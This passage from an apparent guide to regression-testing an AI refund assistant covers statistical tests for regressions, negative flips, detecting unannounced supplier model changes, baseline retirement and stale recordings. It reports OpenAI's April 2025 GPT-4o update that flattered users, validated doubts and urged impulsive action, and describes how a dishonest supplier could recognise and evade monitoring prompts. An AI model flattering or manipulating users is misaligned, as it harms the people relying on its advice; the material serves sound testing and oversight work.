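To rule out a serious loss, the shop has to set a margin, the largest loss it would accept, before running the test. It then passes the candidate only if the data exclude anything larger. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. Suppose the margin is 2 points, and another candidate loses 12 of the 400 cases and gains 10. The net loss is 0.5 points and the p-value is 0.83, so the shop has found no regression. With *b* cases lost, *c* gained and *N* in total, the standard error of the net loss is

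√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² / *N*) / *N* = √(22 − 0.01) / 400 ≈ 0.012

or about 1.2 points. The upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval is therefore 0.5 + 1.645 × 1.17, or about 2.4 points. This is more than the margin, so the shop can't yet say that the candidate is good enough. If the versions were in fact equally good and cases flipped at the same rate, a suite of about 850 cases would have an 80 per cent chance of settling the matter.

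A loss can also be real but small enough to accept. The larger Llama model's fall of 0.3 points was statistically significant, but the upper limit on the fall was about 0.5 points. A company with a margin of 1 point could use the compressed version and save money. Kübler and colleagues similarly argue that a faster model can be worth having despite some loss of accuracy.

Besides pass and fail, AgentAssay has a third verdict, "inconclusive", for results that don't show clearly whether the agent meets the threshold. If an agent has to pass at least 85 per cent of the time and passes 45 of 50 runs, its true rate could plausibly be between 79 and 96 per cent, so the verdict is inconclusive. With 180 passes out of 200, the range narrows to between 85 and 93 per cent, and the agent just passes.

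Its separate rule for comparing two versions is less strict. A candidate passes if the loss isn't significant and the test had enough runs to detect a loss of a chosen size. A loss that narrowly misses significance can therefore pass, even though the data don't rule out a loss of the chosen size. A non-inferiority test is better for a team that needs to rule that out.

### Cases, slices and whole suites

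So far the shop has judged single cases, which need many runs, or the whole suite, which can hide a serious problem. It can also judge slices, groups of related cases. In this example, the candidate loses 24 cases and gains 24, so its overall pass rate hasn't changed:

| Slice | Cases | Pass to fail | Fail to pass | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty goods | 200 | 6 | 12 | 0.24 |
| Unwanted goods | 120 | 4 | 8 | 0.39 |
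| Late deliveries | 40 | 2 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Gift vouchers | 40 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |

The voucher result remains significant after Holm's correction for four tests. It also tells the shop where to look for the fault.

Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) make the argument for slices in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*. They used five OpenAI models from the GPT-3.5 family to label online comments as toxic or non-toxic, and treated each pair of models as a possible update. Across these updates, 10.9 per cent of individual labels went from right to wrong. Of the updates that improved overall accuracy, 87.9 per cent still changed at least one correct label to a wrong one. They concluded that treating every label as a regression test would be unmanageable, while an overall score would give developers too little information to fix anything.

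The losses were also concentrated. In a set of discussions from the programming site GitHub, 90 per cent of the regressions fell on toxic discussions, which made up only 42.5 per cent of the set. One update lowered average accuracy on these discussions by about 17 points but raised it by about 12 on general news comments, so a developer who tested only the news comments would have seen an improvement.

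The effect of an update could also depend on the prompt. Between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, accuracy on the news comments fell from 76.7 to 67.1 per cent with a simple instruction, but rose from 73.3 to 77.4 per cent when the prompt included two examples. These models are old and the study covered a single task, so the percentages may not apply to current systems, but the case for slices doesn't depend on them.

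### Letting software choose the slices

Ma, Yang and Kästner could find these patterns because the GitHub discussions already had topic and severity labels from an earlier study Kästner co-wrote. In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) tried to create slices automatically for a coding agent that fixes reported software problems. Their tool uses the agent's logs to measure things such as how much of its effort goes into testing and how often it returns to the same file. A search algorithm then groups problems where the agent behaved similarly and mostly got the same result, success or failure.

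They divided the 500 problems of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified into slices of 5 to 19 and compared the agent before and after four changes:

| Change | Problems solved before | Problems solved after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| First prompt change | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
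| Second prompt change | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Muse and colleagues counted a slice as worse if it had even one more failure than before, with no allowance for run-to-run variation. Even the second prompt change, which raised the success rate by almost 25 points, made a fifth of the slices worse by this measure. Ignoring run-to-run variation is a serious problem here because most of the slices they chose contained only successes or only failures on the original version, and a slice with only successes can't improve. If such a slice holds ten problems, each of which the agent solves 95 per cent of the time, it has a 40 per cent chance of at least one failure on the next run. Some of the slices in the table may therefore have got worse only by chance, and a rerun of the unchanged agent would show how many.

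On average, more than 97 per cent of the problems in a CASPER slice had the same result, compared with 74 to 84 per cent for two standard clustering methods. The comparison favours CASPER, because its search uses those results to form the slices and the clustering methods don't. The more useful finding is that CASPER can rank the slices by how likely they are to have got worse after running only one to four problems from each on the new version. Its ranking beat a random order by 7.7 to 49.5 per cent on a measure of how early the worse slices appear, and running more problems per slice usually helped.

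For the shop, it seems better to define slices by what matters to customers, such as product type or payment method, and to do so before seeing any results. Anyone who searches enough groups afterwards will find one that looks worse.

Another way to save runs is to remove cases that are unlikely to flip, as Kübler and colleagues suggest. They ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on 12,032 questions with a little randomness and found 5,604 whose result never changed. The remaining questions included 86 to 89 per cent of the flips caused by two kinds of compression.

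This is reasonable for changes that are supposed to leave the model nearly the same, but risky when a new model replaces the old one. Ma, Yang and Kästner ran each comment through the model 20 times and found that 63.8 per cent of regressions were on comments it had labelled the same way every time. The shop should keep cases like the leaking kettle, which the assistant has always got right, because a failure there would be especially informative.

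### Better prompts with worse results

A change to the prompt can cause the same kind of uneven result. Commey's study, in which generic rules damaged a small model's answers about documents, compared five prompts on that task, on extracting data as JSON and on following instructions, with 30 cases for each. The full results for the model, Qwen 2.5 7B, include some large gains (one prompt, a short wrapper that changed little, is left out here):

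| Prompt | Data extraction | Questions about documents | Following instructions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 26 | 20 | 50 of 90 |
| Generic rules added | 22 | 9 | 17 | 48 of 90 |
| Full "improved" system prompt | 30 | 16 | 19 | 65 of 90 |
| Guidance written to avoid conflicts | 25 | 21 | 23 | 69 of 90 |

A team that looked only at the total would choose one of the last two prompts, although both gave worse answers about documents than the original. Extraction scores rose partly because they started low, since the original prompt often produced JSON with other text around it, which the test rejected. The effects also varied between models. The generic rules that greatly lowered Qwen's score on questions about documents raised Llama 3 8B's from 19 to 22.

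Not all of these differences are evidence of a real change. Commey ran each case once. Llama's score on the document questions fell from 19 to 16 with the full prompt, and even if only three cases changed, all for the worse, the p-value would be 0.25. Qwen's fall from 26 to 9 has a p-value below 0.001 whichever individual cases changed. Half of the 30 document questions were variations generated from templates, so they are probably correlated and the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-values indicate. Even so, a fall as large as Qwen's is very unlikely to be chance.

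### When a better version breaks old answers

A negative flip is a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that are negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) instead divides the number of negative flips by the number of cases the old version got right. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) uses a third measure, the share of the new version's errors that are negative flips.

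Suppose an update to the refund assistant fixes 24 of its 40 failures and breaks 8 of the 360 cases it used to pass. The pass rate rises from 90 to 94 per cent. The negative flip rate is 2 per cent of all cases, or 2.2 per cent of those the baseline passed. But 8 of the 24 failures after the update are new, so a third of the customers who get a wrong answer would have got a right one before.

*MUSCLE* (2024) found negative flip rates above 60 per cent in some updates. Flips were more common when the new model was only slightly better overall. Many came from conversation summaries, which the study scored on a continuous scale, so small differences could count as flips. MUSCLE trains a small add-on, called a compatibility adapter, to keep the new model closer to the old model's correct answers. This reduced negative flips and kept most of the gains. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired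 Correct Answers* (2026) describes other methods, which train the new model with a limit on its negative flip rate, or keep the old model running and choose between the two models' answers case by case.

Choosing between answers would be easy if negative flips were predictable. Sheng and Lu tried to predict them for five updates of small open models. In one flip, Qwen 2.5 correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, while Qwen 3 chose the howler monkey. The flips did not simply occur on the questions that were hardest for the old model. The new model's confidence was the best predictor for multiple-choice questions and easier maths, while measures of how far the two models' token probabilities differed helped more often with harder maths and code. No measure worked best for every update.

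Sheng and Lu also showed that a system could use such measures to send risky cases back to the old model. Most shops couldn't copy this directly, because several of the measures need access to the model's internal workings. A shop could still send all voucher claims to the old assistant while it fixes the problem, as long as the supplier hasn't retired that model.

### When a broken case is an acceptable price

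A reasonable argument against giving negative flips special weight is that flips happen even after harmless changes. Kübler and colleagues make this point, and they judge a new version by whether it loses more cases than it gains. By that standard, refusing the update that fixes 24 cases and breaks 8 would harm more customers than it protects.

This argument works well when all mistakes are about equally serious and nobody depends on a particular answer. If the assistant only sorted emails by topic for staff to read, the update would save them 16 corrections per 400 emails, and they would hardly care which emails it got wrong. The argument also works for close decisions such as the badly fitting kettle lid, where customers never got consistent answers.

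An average is a less reliable guide when users have adapted to the old version. They may have learned to check for its usual mistakes but have no reason to expect new ones, and other software may rely on answers that used to be correct. An average is also a poor guide when the losses fall mainly on one group, like the customers with gift vouchers, or when the new mistakes are more serious than the old ones, for example if the new version fixes 24 clumsy apologies but sends 8 refunds to the wrong account.

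Before testing any candidate, the shop can allow for both situations by listing the few cases that must not get worse. A failure on one of these would block the release if repeated runs confirmed it. The shop could judge the remaining cases by slice, with a smaller margin for slices where a mistake costs customers money.

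## Detecting a change nobody announced

In the comparisons so far, the shop knew a change was coming and could run the old and new versions side by side. Now suppose the assistant starts refusing more refunds, although nobody at the shop has changed the prompt, the returns policy or the code. The supplier may have replaced the model, stored its numbers with fewer digits, updated the serving software or edited instructions that the shop never sees. The shop can no longer run the old version, so it can only compare new outputs with ones it saved earlier.

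### What a fixed version name promises

Suppliers let developers request a fixed version of a model, often called a snapshot, by name. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the company never updates the weights (the numbers a model learned in training) or the configuration behind an existing name. The promise doesn't cover the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic, and Anthropic warns that updates to these occasionally cause small differences in behaviour.

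Google says only that its stable models "usually don't change". OpenAI recommends pinned versions because behaviour can change between snapshots. In 2023 it pledged not to make changes that affect a pinned model's outputs, according to a passage quoted in *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, a post on its developer forum.

Other model names are designed to point to different models over time. OpenAI pointed `chat-latest` to a new snapshot on October 7, 2026. When Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview in March 2026, it pointed the old name to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. A business that missed the announcement would have got a different model without editing anything.

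In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined disclosures by nine suppliers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. All nine offered versioned names, but only two published which snapshots their general names currently point to. The name `deepseek-chat` stayed the same through ten documented releases in 19 months. None of the nine suppliers gave outsiders a way to check that the model answering a request is the one described in the supplier's safety report. The model name in a response is only the supplier's own statement.

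### Comparing two samples of text

The shop can watch for changes itself by sending a fixed set of short prompts at regular intervals. It stores a sample of replies while it is happy with the assistant and compares later samples with that one. The prompts don't have to be about refunds, because changing a model for one purpose usually alters its other answers slightly. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) reports that training a Llama model further on computer code detectably changed how it continued passages from Wikipedia.

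Their method is a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of replies could plausibly have come from the same source. Suppose one of the shop's prompts is for the most likely cause of a dripping kettle, in one word. The stored sample has nine replies of "seal" and one of "crack", while the new sample has three of "seal" and seven of "crack".

The test starts by measuring the distance between the samples. Count two replies as similar (1) if they match and dissimilar (0) if they don't. Within the stored sample, 36 of the 45 possible pairs match, an average similarity of 0.80. Within the new sample, 24 of 45 match, or 0.53. If the shop pairs each stored reply with each new one, 34 of 100 pairs match, or 0.34. The distance is

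*D* = 0.80 + 0.53 − 2 × 0.34 = 0.65

*D* is large when replies resemble others from their own sample more than they resemble replies from the other sample.

The shop then estimates how large *D* could get by chance. It mixes all 20 replies, splits them at random into two groups of ten and recalculates the distance, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If the model hasn't changed, the real division into old and new is equivalent to a random one. Only about 2 per cent of the random splits give a distance of 0.65 or more. This is below the shop's threshold of 5 per cent, so it concludes that the outputs have changed.

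Longer replies rarely match in full, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token. With 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the test typically detected models that had been compressed or watermarked (made to leave a hidden statistical pattern that marks their text as machine-written) 77.4 per cent of the time. The test was much less sensitive to the mildest compression they tried, which stores each of the model's numbers in 16 bits instead of 32.

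In summer 2024 the researchers applied the test to 31 endpoints, each one company's service for one model. All of them offered Llama models, whose weights are public, so the researchers could run the originals for comparison. Eleven of the 31 gave detectably different outputs. Some differences were as large as those between unrelated models. For example, the outputs of Perplexity's version of one small Llama model were about as far from the original's as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. No audit cost more than a dollar.

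In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found the test less dependable. It detected compression less than 20 per cent of the time on smaller models. It did better on larger ones, but no better than chance when only a fifth of the replies came from the compressed model. Ordinary benchmarks were hardly more useful. Compressing Llama 3 70B lowered its score on a large multiple-choice test from 78.2 to 77.8 per cent, and few customers could afford to measure so small a fall.

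A shop that tests every day at the 5 per cent level should expect about 18 false alarms a year. It could set a stricter threshold or act only if the alarm recurs on a fresh sample.

### Token probabilities as a cheaper signal

Detecting a small change in a model's probabilities from its text alone takes many replies. If the chance of a particular word falls from 90 to 88 per cent, a tester would need about 3,800 replies from each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. If the supplier returns token probabilities, the tester can see the change almost directly, apart from small fluctuations caused by the server's rounding.

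Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used the single letter "x" as their whole prompt and requested one token in reply, together with the logarithms of the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. They repeated this several times and averaged the values for each token. If *aᵢ* is the old average for token *i* and *aᵢ*′ the new one, the distance over *k* tokens is

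*S* = (|*a*₁ − *a*₁′| + … + |*aₖ* − *aₖ*′|) / *k*

Shuffling then gives the chance distribution, as before.

They tried three methods on 290 changed versions of five small open models. The changes included extra training, deleted weights and random noise, and many were tiny. The detection score below is the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher reading than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5.

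| Method | Detection score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Text comparison (Gao and colleagues) | 0.67 | $146 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| Token probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |

The margins of error for the last two overlap, so the clearest advantage of token probabilities over the algebra questions is the price.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 commercial endpoints hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, or nearly one per endpoint per year. None were among the 19 OpenAI endpoints, and 34 affected models with public weights. The researchers had no way to confirm these changes. They wrote to several of the companies about earlier suspected changes. Two replied that they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply.

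Many customers can't use this method. Only 23 per cent of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter returned token probabilities, and Cai and colleagues list Anthropic among the suppliers that returned none in March 2025.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get similar sensitivity from text alone. The researchers look for prompts where two candidates for the first token are almost tied at temperature zero, as with the "Queens" and "New York City" answers about Feynman. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the two answers disappears. The test gets its sensitivity from the same near-ties that make exact-match tests unreliable. With five prompts and three replies to each, the method scored 0.9 on a similar set of altered models, and hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year.

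This works best on models that accept a temperature of zero, which some of the newest don't. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) adds that a team may have to find new near-ties after each change, and uses one fixed set of prompts for every model instead.

### The dispute over GPT-4

A change in outputs can look like a loss of ability when only the format has changed. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*. The share of the programs GPT-4 wrote that ran without any edits fell from 52 to 10 per cent, and many people took this as proof that the model had got worse.

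At least part of the fall came from added formatting. The June version tended to put its code between markers that a chat window uses to display code in a box. The researchers ran each reply unedited, so any reply with these markers failed even if the code between them was correct.

OpenAI offered the March and June models under separate dated names, and Chauvin and colleagues note in their 2025 paper that these were explicitly different versions. People have nonetheless cited the study as evidence of silent updates, including Chishti and colleagues, who say that the fall happened without any version change. The study did show that the newer version behaved differently, and a developer who used the general name `gpt-4` could have encountered that difference without choosing to switch versions.

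A team can separate changes in formatting from changes in ability by scoring every reply twice, once as it arrived and once with the formatting removed. Suppose the refund assistant starts putting the same markers around its JSON. The payment software can't read it, so every refund fails. If the amount inside is still 37.95, the assistant is as good at working out refunds as it was before, and a programmer can fix the fault by stripping the markers. Stripping them won't correct an amount that has changed to 34.00.

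### Three faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers were getting worse. At first this looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), but Anthropic traced it to three faults. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. At its worst, the routing fault affected 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On September 12, Anthropic announced in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes.

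A pinned version name would not have protected a customer, since routing and sampling are among the things that Anthropic's current promise leaves out.

Anthropic said its evaluations had missed the problems users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The routing fault would also have barely changed an overall score. If the misrouted requests scored 10 points lower on a test, the average would have fallen by only 1.6 points. A comparison of text samples might have missed the fault too, given what Cai and colleagues found when a fifth of replies came from a different model. The shop should therefore look at individual bad replies and customers' complaints, even when its averages look steady.

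In the clearest cases from 2026, an existing model name began to point to a different model. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. On January 29, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to an entirely different model with 14 billion parameters. It had announced the change, but a customer who didn't read the changelog would have seen only different replies under the same name.

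Changes can also affect behaviour that matters more than wording. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, using a model name that OpenAI can redirect to updated versions. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

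### What an alarm establishes

An alarm from any of these tests means that the outputs have changed, but the new ones may be better. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, the distance between two services' outputs explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in the difference between their accuracy on programming problems. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring how often two versions choose a different outcome for the same request, such as answering, declining or passing it to a person. It treats those requests as ones to inspect, not as failures.

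After an alarm, the shop can replay its recorded cases to decide whether the change is harmful. For close decisions like the badly fitting lid, this works only if the shop has already recorded the distribution of the old version's responses.

These tests are also poor at identifying causes. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test for substituted models that flagged a different model 78 per cent of the time and a slight change of temperature 8 per cent of the time. It also flagged the same model 61 per cent of the time when only the reasoning effort had changed. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest suppliers choose their own sampling settings, default instructions and serving software, usually without documenting them. A test that compares a service with a single reference copy can wrongly flag any of these choices as a substituted model.

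The shop can narrow down the cause by sending bare prompts straight to the model and sending complete refund requests through its own software, with the date, policy and order held fixed. If the replies to the bare prompts change, the cause is almost certainly on the supplier's side. If only the replies to the refund requests change, the shop should first check whether its software still assembles those requests in the same way.

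Passing a test doesn't prove that nothing has changed. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used the method of Gao and colleagues to check unofficial resellers of well-known models. It warns that a pass applies only to the samples tested.

### Whether a supplier could recognise the test

A supplier can easily recognise a request that contains only the letter "x" and arrives every hour. Cai and colleagues describe how a dishonest supplier could send prompts that match known benchmarks to the genuine model and all others to a cheaper one. It could also store old probabilities and return them whenever the test prompt arrives. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) argue that a supplier who tried this would risk inconsistencies elsewhere, and that being discovered would damage its reputation more than an undisclosed update would.

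That argument is fairly convincing for a large supplier with many customers, but less so for an obscure reseller. The shop can make evasion harder by keeping its prompts private, replacing some of them regularly and mixing them with normal traffic. Recorded refund requests blend in well but cost more than single-letter prompts, so the shop might send the requests weekly and the short prompts daily. It should also read its contract, since Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine suppliers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it.

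Stronger proof would need the supplier's help. Cai and colleagues suggest running models inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can certify which software and weights it is using. In their trial with a small Llama model, this reduced the server's output by less than 3 per cent when it handled 64 requests at once. The customer would then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the supplier.

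## Updating, replacing and deleting recorded tests

A recorded test is a pair (*s*, *m*(*s*)), a pre-state and the result it led to. When the test fails, a tester can accept the new result, which replaces only the second part and gives (*s*, *m*′(*s*)). Recording again replaces both parts and gives (*s*′, *m*′(*s*′)), which is a new test and needs the same checks as any other new test.

| Decision | When it is right | Example |
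|---|---|---|
| Fix the assistant | The new result is worse | The assistant leaves out the delivery charge |
| Accept the new result | The pre-state is still realistic, and the new result is at least as good | The message now also says when the money will arrive |
| Record again | The assistant no longer receives anything like the old pre-state | The look-up tool returns its data in a new layout |
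| Delete the test | The shop no longer does what the case covers | The shop has stopped accepting gift vouchers |

If the shop has stored 20 results for a case, accepting a change means replacing all 20.

Engineers at Meta can update a failing TestGen test with one click, and Alshahwan and colleagues leave that choice to the engineer who changed the code. This suits ordinary code, because engineers know which differences they intended. But a programmer who shortens the refund assistant's prompt may not know whether a badly fitting lid counts as a fault, and she also wants her change to go through. Zhou recommends expert review before a team accepts changed behaviour, separate roles for developers and independent testers, and rules agreed in advance about which results block a release. In the shop, a programmer could accept format changes, and whoever is responsible for refunds could review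 changes to decisions and amounts.

### Five hours of reading

A model upgrade makes this routine harder to follow because nobody at the shop intended any particular difference. Suppose the shop switches models and the new answers differ from 160 of the 400 recorded ones. Reading those 160 at two minutes each takes 5 hours and 20 minutes. After the first 30 harmless rewordings, most reviewers will be tempted to accept the rest unread.

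Developers already update ordinary snapshots by accident, and frequent changes probably make this worse. Fujita and colleagues cite their earlier finding that 8.2 per cent of commits (saved sets of code changes) in projects with snapshot tests included snapshot updates. One developer in their survey warned that reviewers skim files that appear in every change.

The shop can reduce the reading by grouping the differences. Perhaps 90 of the new answers add an offer to track the refund, 40 ask for a photo first, 20 leave out the order number, and 10 have nothing in common. A reviewer who reads ten answers from each of the three large groups and all of the last ten reads 40 answers in 80 minutes. However, one of the 90 answers might also give the wrong amount and go unnoticed because it looks like the others.

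A random sample gives a firmer limit on how many mistakes the reviewer has missed. If 14 of the 160 answers were mistakes, a random sample of 30 would include none of them only about 5 per cent of the time. So a reviewer who reads 30 and finds nothing wrong can be fairly confident that there are fewer than 14 mistakes. That limit may be acceptable if the mistakes are clumsy wording, but not if they are payments to the wrong customer.

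The shop should therefore have a program check all 160 answers against its must-hold rules before anybody reads them. These rules include the right amount, the right account and a look-up before every payment. The button that accepts a whole group should not work on an answer that breaks any of them.

Whoever accepts a group should also record their name, the version concerned and the reason. A reason such as "Photo now required, agreed with returns team" will help the next person who wonders why the baseline includes a request for photos. A written reason won't catch a mistake by itself, but it makes hasty reviews easy to spot afterwards, such as 160 acceptances in four minutes with the reason "fine".

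### When recordings go stale

A recording can become useless even when the assistant is working properly, often because its tools have changed. On September 17, 2026, Google released a new version of its Antigravity agent that replaced `write_file(path, content)` with `write_to_file`, which had four differently named arguments. Edits now replaced ranges of lines instead of whole files. The old version shut down 18 days later, so a recorded call to `write_file` no longer matches anything the agent does. According to Google, developers who ran the agent on Google's servers and read only the final text only had to change the version name. A test that compared only that text would also have kept working.

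Providers also remove settings. Anthropic removed temperature from the version of its interface dated October 21, 2026, and that version returns an error if a request includes it. The kettle case, recorded at a temperature of 1.0, would fail on that version until somebody deleted the setting from the case. A case recorded at 0.3 on an older model could not run on it under its original conditions.

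A new policy can change the correct outcome of a recorded case. If a lawyer cuts the time limit for faults from 30 days to 10, the customer who wrote on day 12 should now get a refusal. The shop can put the new policy into the pre-state and record the case again. It may also want to keep the old version, because an assistant that approves the claim under both policies is not using the policy it is given.

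When the prompt changes, the replay should use the new prompt and keep the rest of the pre-state fixed, because the prompt is usually what the shop wants to test. The shop should keep the old prompt in its own files so that it can rerun the baseline. OpenAI used to let developers store prompts on its servers and refer to them by an identifier, but OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for that service. The company's platform for storing and running evaluations had the same shutdown date, so some teams had to move their tests as well as their prompts.

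Customers' requests also change, so recent conversations probably predict the next version's behaviour better than old ones. No test fails when requests change. If voucher claims rise from 2 to 12 per cent of requests, a suite with eight voucher cases out of 400 will pass as before, even though eight is now too few. To notice this, the shop has to compare the mix of cases in its suite with last month's traffic.

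### When the supplier retires the baseline

After a supplier retires a model, the shop can no longer sample the baseline. As of early December 2026, suppliers' notice periods vary a good deal. Among the table's sources, AWS's *Model lifecycle* covers models offered through Amazon's Bedrock service, and Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* reproduces Google's announcements.

| Supplier | Notice before retirement | Requests after that date |
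|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Fail |
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for most models and 3 for specialised variants; previews may get only 2 weeks | Fail |
| Google | 29 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 14 days for Gemini 4 Argon | Go to a different model |
| Amazon Bedrock | 6 months for most models, 45 days for others | Fail |

Microsoft sets a retirement date 18 months after a model's launch and offers the replacement about 90 days before it retires the old model, which leaves time to compare the two side by side.

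A shop may not get the longest of these periods. OpenAI announced on October 14, 2026 that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on January 14, three months later. On Bedrock, AWS warns that customers may lose access to a retiring model after 15 days without using it, so a shop that ran its baseline once a month could lose the model before its retirement date.

Google's redirects are more dangerous for testing than failed requests. Since October 8, Google has answered requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash with Gemini 3.8 Flash. A team that compared the two models after that date would have been comparing 3.8 with itself, and would have found close agreement. The test should check the model name in each response.

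The shop therefore has to store enough baseline results in advance. If it has *n*₀ stored runs of a case with pass rate *p*₀, and makes *n*₁ runs of the candidate with pass rate *p*₁, the standard error of the difference is

√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n*₀ + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) / *n*₁)

More runs of the candidate reduce only the right-hand term. With 20 stored runs of a case that passes 90 per cent of the time, the smallest fall the shop would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting is about 19 percentage points, even with unlimited runs of the candidate. With 200 stored runs, it is about 6 points.

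The shop could store 200 runs for each of the 40 cases where the decision is close or a mistake would be serious, and 5 for each of the other 360. That makes 9,800 runs, or about 160 a day during a 60-day notice period. It should keep the full outputs, not just the grades. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers doesn't face this deadline, because it can keep the old model for as long as it likes.

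Comparing each candidate with the oldest stored results as well as the latest would reveal losses that build up over several upgrades. Each new version normally becomes the baseline for the next one. If the shop accepts losses of up to 2 points, five upgrades in a row could lose 1.5 points each and all pass, leaving the assistant 7.5 points worse than at the start.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it knew something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

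The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial in separate tests. One trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI compared the new version with the old one. Its standard evaluations looked good, and in a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it launched the new version.

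Replaying recorded conversations on both versions would have helped only with the right comparison function:

| What the test compares | Likely result for the update |
|---|---|
| Full text | Nearly every reply differs, as after any update |
| Accuracy on maths and coding | Little change |
| Which reply users prefer | The new version looks better |
| How often a reply endorses a risky plan without mentioning the risk | The new version does so more often |
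| Whether two people describing the same quarrel from opposite sides both hear that they are right | The new version does this more often |

The results for accuracy and preference fit what OpenAI reported. The last two are predictions, since OpenAI has not published such a comparison, but they follow closely from its description of the fault. The old version would have been useful here because testers could have used it to notice a sharp rise in agreement without first deciding how much agreement is too much.

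Someone has to think of a fault such as sycophancy before they can test for it. OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk for some time, and the company's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. For faults that nobody has named, the best hope is probably to show people 50 pairs of old and new replies, without saying which is which, and ask what has changed. The expert testers felt that something had changed without seeing such pairs, but a pattern across 50 pairs would have been harder to dismiss.

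OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

### When the recorded version has the fault

Suppose OpenAI had started recording on April 26, with the sycophantic version as its baseline. The restored version would have complimented users less and disagreed with them more often. If a judge model had checked whether each reply was as supportive as the recorded one, it would have failed many of them, and the repair would have looked like a regression.

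The shop could make the same mistake on a smaller scale. Suppose 12 of its 400 recordings leave out a delivery charge the customer was owed. A new version pays the charge in all 12 cases but makes mistakes in 5 others, so the suite reports 17 failures, 12 of which are improvements. Because those 12 are alike, a hurried reviewer may well take them for the most serious regression and change the prompt until the assistant underpays customers again.

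Rules that don't depend on the recorded answer avoid this trap. For example, the new version would pass a check that the refund equals the price plus the delivery charge. For everything else, the shop can label each recording as checked and right, known to be wrong, or unchecked. When a test based on a known-wrong recording fails, somebody should check whether the new answer is a fix. Hiding which answer is the recorded one also helps reviewers, because people easily assume that the old answer is the standard.

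### Keeping some cases back

A recorded case stops being informative once it has influenced the system it is meant to test. Suppose the team adds the leaking-kettle conversation to the system prompt as a worked example. The assistant will then almost certainly pass the kettle test because the prompt contains the answer, but the pass is little evidence of how it would handle a customer with a faulty toaster. Training a model on the shop's logs has the same effect if the logs include the test cases. Zhou notes that, according to the literature on validating medical AI, training and test data should be carefully separated.

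Cases can also leak without anybody copying them. Suppose the team writes 20 prompts, each with a 90 per cent chance of passing any given case, and runs all 400 cases once with each prompt. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The best of the 20 will score about 93 per cent on average, and the team will think it has found an improvement of nearly 3 points. Automatic tools that try hundreds of prompts make this worse.

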